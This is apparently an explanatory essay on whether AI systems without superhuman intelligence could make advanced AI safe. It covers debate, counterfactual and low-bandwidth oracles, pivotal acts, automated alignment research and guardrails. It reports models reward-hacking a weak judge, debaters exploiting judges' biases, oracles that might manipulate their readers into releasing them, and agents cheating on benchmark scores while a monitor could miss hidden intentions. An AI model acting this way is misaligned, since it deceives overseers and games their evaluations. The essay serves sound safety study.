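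Debate may matter more during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge read the solutions unaided, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge stayed about as accurate as before. With the critic, the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model according to the true answers.

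This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the criticisms. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Hackenburg's human listeners seem to have had a similar weakness.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided with a debater who exploited a cognitive bias in about 62% of cases, and only 13 of their 194 written explanations alluded to a bias. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debate can lead to the right verdict and still mislead the judge, because a debater can choose how to frame true evidence.

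Researchers had to measure accuracy on questions with known answers, so we don't know how well debate works on questions that nobody can answer without it.

### Oracles with little to gain from manipulation

Debate is meant to make judges harder to fool. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, instead try to ensure that a machine gains nothing by fooling its readers. They propose two designs that should be safe even if the machine has unlimited intelligence, seeks only reward, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it from their control.

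The "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. After it answers, a random draw decides what happens. Usually its operators shut it down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer. Occasionally they never see the answer, an event called an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

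where o is the machine's answer, F is the true value, I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score for stating the expected value of F.

Suppose a miller asks for the price of a tonne of wheat in three months, with a 1% chance of erasure and the scoring rule

S = 1,000 − (F − o)².

The machine calculates that, if nobody reads its answer, the price has a 60% chance of being £180 and a 40% chance of being £230, so the expected price is £200. In an erasure, an answer of £200 would score 400 on average, compared with 0 for £180 and −500 for £230, so the machine answers £200. If there is no erasure, the miller reads the forecast and the machine earns nothing. If there is an erasure and the price turns out to be £180, the machine earns 1,000 − 20² = 600. A message that tricked the miller would earn nothing if the miller read it and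 would score badly if nobody did.

This machine can't predict what will happen once people know its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the forecast for a company, its profit was a fixed number, such as 6. If people saw it, the profit became 70% of that number plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what a company would make if nobody saw the forecast, so it answered 6. When people saw that answer, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have been right once published. Likewise, for the bank whose customers panic at a high figure, the machine would report the 2% risk that exists when they see no forecast.

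The machine also can't usefully answer a question unless the correct answer will become known even if the machine's own answer is erased. If doctors ask whether a new treatment works, someone has to test the treatment whenever the answer is erased. People must also do without the erased answer, because asking a second oracle the same question would give the first an incentive to account for what people will read. Learning is slow as well, since with one question a day and a 1% chance of erasure, the machine would receive fewer than four scores a year.

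The "low-bandwidth oracle" can only choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. People read its choice, and it earns its reward when the outcome is known. If the question is which of several shares will do best next week, the reward might be

R = (n − r)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of shares on the list and r is the rank of the chosen one at the end of the week. With five shares, the machine earns 1 if its choice comes first and 0 if it comes last. If it picks the share it expects to do best and that share comes second, it earns (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75.

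A machine that can only name one of five shares can't write a persuasive letter, but it also can't explain its choice, design a drug, or give any answer that its operators didn't think of. Splitting a longer answer between several machines is risky because the parts could form a dangerous message together. For example, operators who trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 answers, might ask two machines for half each of a 10-bit answer, which allows 1,024. They would need to verify and reward the first half before asking for the second.

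People read the low-bandwidth oracle's choice, so it also shouldn't answer questions where that choice could bring about the result. If investors trust the oracle, naming a share may push up the price, and the oracle may do best by naming the share that investors will most eagerly buy on its recommendation.

| Question | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What will wheat cost in three months? | Yes, if the forecast would not affect the price | Yes, from a list of price ranges, under the same condition |
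| Will this bank fail once its customers have read the forecast? | No, it gives the risk if they read nothing | No, it might choose the forecast that it can make come true |
| How should doctors treat this new disease? | Only if someone tests the hidden answer after an erasure | Only as a choice between listed treatments |
| What did the builders of Stonehenge call it? | No, nothing can settle the answer | No, for the same reason |

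Armstrong and O'Rourke find a way to ask the low-bandwidth oracle some questions whose answers are hard to judge, such as which research project on a list deserves funding. The funder could pay for the machine's choice and for another project picked at random, then reward the machine according to how much better its choice turned out. They allow this comparison to be entirely subjective, which brings back the problem of the vault. The machine would then earn the most reward by choosing the project that will look most successful to the funder, which may not be the one that achieves the most.

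## Would a machine without superhuman intelligence be enough to make advanced AI safe?

An Oracle that picks research projects slightly better than chance is useful to a funder. Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have a much higher standard for usefulness, which is whether the machine would reduce the danger from other, more powerful AI.

### Why this is a higher bar

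A right answer about a tax form is worth the same to its user whatever other people's software does. Safety from powerful AI depends on everyone who can build it. Suppose ten companies each build one powerful system, and each system has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

A machine that made one company's system perfectly safe would lower the combined risk only to 37%. If the machine instead found a way to halve each system's risk, and all ten companies used it, the combined risk would fall to 22%.

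Time also matters more in AI safety. A late answer to a tax question may lead to a fine, but a safety method that arrives a year after the first dangerous system may be useless. People can learn from an ordinary machine's mistakes, but a bad enough mistake about powerful AI might kill everyone.

### A safe oracle with little to report

Arbital's example of a machine that does not meet this standard is the "Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle". Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is a short list of axioms from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows. People choose a statement, and the machine searches for a proof of it from the axioms. A simple separate program checks every step and outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. In the strictest version, people never see the proof, and they destroy the machine afterwards.

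This leaves the machine almost no way to influence anyone. It can't fake a 1, because the checker accepts only valid proofs, but it can withhold a proof, so a 0 shows only that it didn't supply one. According to Arbital, people might be able to build such a system safely, but there is no apparent way to use it against the larger danger.

A one-bit answer that the Riemann hypothesis is provable would thrill mathematicians, but it wouldn't help anyone control an AI agent. Safety researchers seldom have a precise statement that they only need to check for provability. Most of their work is finding the right statement, such as a mathematical definition of a program that lets people switch it off. A machine that suggested definitions would help more, but it would also influence how people design AI, which the one-bit limit was meant to prevent.

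The example may be slightly too pessimistic. "No input can make this program reveal its passwords" is also a mathematical statement, once someone has precisely defined the program and the passwords. Proofs of such statements could make computers harder for AI agents to break into, but they would not stop anyone from building a dangerous agent.

### The argument that no weak act is enough

Yudkowsky generalises this point in "AGI Ruin" (2022), an essay that MIRI publishes on its website. His argument has five main premises:

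1. A sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so its builders would get no second try.
2. Nobody can remove the danger just by declining to build such an AI. Suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to.
3. Building a weak, safe system doesn't change what those others do. A sponge is very safe too.
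4. Someone therefore has to use AI for a "pivotal" act, one large enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous AI. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power required.
5. No act is large enough to do this and also easy enough for a machine that is safe because it is weak.

He concludes that the builders would have to run a machine able to kill everyone and trust that they had designed it not to. They couldn't train it on thousands of failed attempts at the dangerous task itself, so its good behaviour would have to carry over from safer tasks.

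To support the fifth premise, Yudkowsky argues that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one, and that there is no reason to expect one to exist. If people of ordinary ability could stop every dangerous project, they could do it now, without AI. They can't, partly because other people of similar ability don't want to be stopped.

One reply is that protection need not come from a single act. In the example of the ten companies, a method that only halved each company's risk prevented nearly half of the expected catastrophes. But that result depends on the assumption that each company's risk started at 5%. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is close to certain with present methods. If each company's risk were 99%, halving it would leave about one chance in a thousand that all ten avoided catastrophe. Much of the dispute about weak machines is therefore about how dangerous AI is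 without them.

Another reply, to the second premise, is that governments might agree to stop dangerous projects, as people of ordinary intelligence have negotiated arms treaties before. Yudkowsky answers that even if all the powerful actors held back, this would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide. But delay can be valuable because it gives slower, safer research time to succeed.

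*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* accepts that a pivotal act is needed and proposes using a very capable but untrusted machine to help with it. People would confine the machine, give it mathematically specified problems, and check its answers with interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a much stronger machine. If each round has an even chance of exposing a false claim, 20 rounds leave less than one chance in a million of missing it, so people could trust an answer without trusting the machine. But they would still need a mathematical problem whose solution would stop other developers, and a solution could meet every stated condition yet have a harmful property that nobody thought to rule out.

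Other critics propose a machine that is superhuman at one decisive task, such as designing tiny molecular machines, but no better than people at persuasion or hacking. Yudkowsky thinks the most effective problem-solving methods carry over to other tasks, just as a system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. AlphaFold shows that some superhuman abilities stay narrow, but it learned from a large collection of known protein structures, and nobody has a similar collection of successful pivotal acts.

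### A researcher at about human level

The best-known argument that a machine without superhuman intelligence would be enough comes from Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI. In 2022 he argued that human researchers may be unable to find a permanent solution to alignment, but that they only need a "minimal viable product", a business term for the simplest version of something that does its job. Here it would be an AI good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to help people align a slightly more capable successor, which would then help with the next one.

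In 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever started a team at OpenAI to carry out a plan of this kind. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team aimed to build a trustworthy AI system that can do research at a human level and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.

Keeping the first machine at human level is attractive because people could still check its work, while copies of it would provide thousands of extra researchers. It is less clear how far the plan can stay at that level. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* reads it as requiring models just above human level, and asks whether such models can do the research without containing agents of their own. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* likewise says AI companies are relying on slightly superhuman AI. It objects that they would be using an untested technique on a problem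 they already consider too hard for themselves.

Small chances of failure also add up over a chain of successors. If each machine has a 97% chance of aligning the next, the chance that eight steps in a row succeed is 0.97^8, or about 78%. Later machines might be better at alignment, which would raise the odds, or they might inherit an early mistake and make it harder to find.

Another commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that choosing strategies because they look promising to a human reviewer also rewards those that only look promising. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop this worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They focus on serious research errors that neither people nor machines notice, rather than on sabotage by machines or failures the developer recognizes. Such errors could leave the developer confident in a successor that is unsafe.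 Making the machine more honest would not remove this risk, because an honest researcher can still be wrong.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests starting with experimental work. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of tests on the methods people use to evaluate research, and people could then use the improved methods to judge work that is harder to test.

### Ten failures with a score

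Two studies from the summer of 2026 show how much of this research AI could already do. In the more encouraging one, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten known failures in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each team worked on one failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and shared the results.

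Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

They then combined these fractions using a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on each of two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given 53%. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. A method also failed if it made the trained model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

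The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not tried to improve, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the chips for training, while one person's eight hours would cost $1,200.

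Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. People submitted one idea and never saw how it performed, whereas the agents revised theirs repeatedly, and their result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human proposals closed 20% on average, but the best human proposal came much closer to the agents' result.

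A smaller experiment resembles a step in Leike's chain. Claude Sonnet 5, the slightly weaker of the two models on a general capability index, produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version had closed 65% of the gap on a test covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The best data set had only about 2,400 examples, though Anthropic's own training has to address many more than ten failures.

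Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated what they were doing, so the same check might miss a machine that hid its intentions.

The study also appeared under the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower wording, "well-characterized" failures, is more accurate, because the agents could improve only what a benchmark measured, and there is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has noticed.

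### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on less measurable research. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model stop resembling its usual data.

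An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credit for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's work on the conference's 1-to-6 scale. They gave one of the agent's papers a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without help. Their judgement was much worse. They began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original authors' first ones, but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers criticised the drafts over repeated rounds of revision, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

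When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same faults, although this agent used its whole budget in just over two days. They point out that two papers are a small sample, that the reviewers knew an AI had done the work, and that some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself out of control. But the reviewers' complaints about weak tests and unsupported conclusions are specific enough that bias is unlikely to explain them all.

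Claude Opus 4.8 did the research in both main experiments. It outdid experienced people at low cost when it had a score to improve, but failed when it had to decide for itself what would count as progress. Since the model was the same, the difference probably owes more to the tasks. This supports the modest part of Leike's argument, that a machine can help with alignment before it is superhuman in general. It doesn't show that the machine could take over all of the research, which includes deciding what to measure.

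Both studies used agents that planned their own work and ran their own experiments. They are therefore evidence about how much ability alignment research requires, but provide little evidence about whether a machine without agency could do it. Part of Chen's set-up might work with an Oracle, because a separate program already evaluated each trained model. Ordinary code could also run the training and ask the Oracle which method to try next. Neither study tested this.

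### Many services instead of one mind

Leike's plan centres on a machine that can do a researcher's work. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) starts instead from the many separate systems that companies build for particular tasks. Drexler expects AI to develop into a wide range of services, such as translation, engineering design and developing new services. Together they could do almost anything a superintelligence could, although no single system would need every ability or need to pursue goals of its own.

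A space transport project, for example, could use one service to generate designs, another to test them and a third to estimate costs, while people chose between the results. Developers could test each service separately and limit the information it received. They could also improve services centrally, as in Drexler's example of self-driving cars, where a company can collect data from a million vehicles and test new software before sending it to all of them.

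This supports the claim that useful machines don't need broad goals. It gives less support to the claim that they don't need superhuman ability, because Drexler expects the services to become superintelligent collectively, and some of them individually. He also accepts that the services could help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build.

Drexler doubted that there would be a compelling advantage to training one undifferentiated system for conversation, driving and AI research. General language models now handle many tasks that once needed separate programs, which counts against his forecast. Yet developers still combine components in the way he described. Chen and colleagues used separate agents to survey earlier research, propose methods and check for cheating. The proposers and the checker ran on the same model, however, so the checker may well share the proposers' blind spots.

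### A guard for other people's agents

The Predictor in Bengio's Scientist AI could check another company's agent as well as its own answers. Bengio and colleagues propose that an agent submit each action to this guardrail, which would block any action with too high a risk of harm. They also want to use Scientist AI to speed up science and help design safer superintelligent systems.

A guard may not need to be as capable as the agent it checks, because it can block whatever it doesn't understand. But blocking too many harmless actions makes the agent less useful. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous. A guard that stops 99% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones lets one dangerous action through and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. A less capable guard might have to block 20% of the harmless actions, or about 200,000, to catch as many dangerous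 ones, and few owners would then leave it switched on.

So the guard's ability has to increase to some extent with the agent's. A guard with expert knowledge could recognise an attempt to copy a password file, but it might approve the first step of a harmful plan that no expert would understand. Guarding a superhuman agent without severely limiting what it can do may require a guard that is superhuman at predicting harm, even if the guard has no goals.

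A critic of the proposal thinks it separates agents from non-agents too sharply. For example, a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays whichever move it rates highest. Bengio and colleagues concede that people could misuse Scientist AI in this way by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it what happened. They want technical safeguards, security around the system and laws to prevent this misuse.

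Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, argues in "Keep the Future Human" (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. Under his proposal, developers could still build systems that lack at least one of the three, such as AlphaFold or a chatbot that only answers questions. He would enforce this separation by law, with limits on the computing power used to train and run AI and strict legal liability for developers who combine all three properties.

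His proposal allows an Oracle to be very intelligent, so it doesn't depend on human-level machines being enough. But a short script can turn such an Oracle into an agent, so regulators would have to watch what customers do with a model as well as what its developer sells.

### When competitors build agents anyway

Drexler is the most optimistic about competitors. He thinks that agents with broad goals offer little that services can't provide, and that companies and governments have little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Branwen's argument about incentives leads to the opposite conclusion, and AI companies' heavy investment in agents supports Branwen. Drexler also expects that any dangerous agent would appear in a world that already had superintelligent services to defend itself. That would help only if the defenders built those services before anyone built a dangerous agent, and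 the services would themselves have superhuman intelligence.

Leike's plan can work even if competitors build agents, as long as alignment research produces results before their systems become dangerous and they then use those results. Chen's study gives some reason to expect that they would, because competitors would lose little by adopting a method that needs little training and leaves a model's measured abilities mostly intact. Getting the results in time is harder. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

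A guardrail protects people only from agents whose owners install it. A competitor may remove a guardrail that blocks too much useful work, so Bengio's proposal needs either a very accurate guardrail or a law that requires one. Aguirre relies on governments to make competitors, including those in rival countries, comply with limits on computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering those limits as better algorithms made the same chips more capable.

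Yudkowsky assumes that at least one competitor will neither stop, nor adopt a safe method, nor obey a rule. If he is right, and that competitor's system would be as deadly as he expects, safety would require a machine powerful enough to stop it.

How capable a helpful machine must be also depends on how soon competitors could build a dangerous one. Suppose the remaining safety research would take 500 people 20 years, or 10,000 person-years. If the first dangerous system were ten years away, machines equal to another 500 researchers would be enough. If it were six months away, they would have to equal another 19,500, assuming the work could be divided among them. If each step had to wait for the one before, extra copies of a human-level researcher would not help, and the machine would have to think faster or better than people do.
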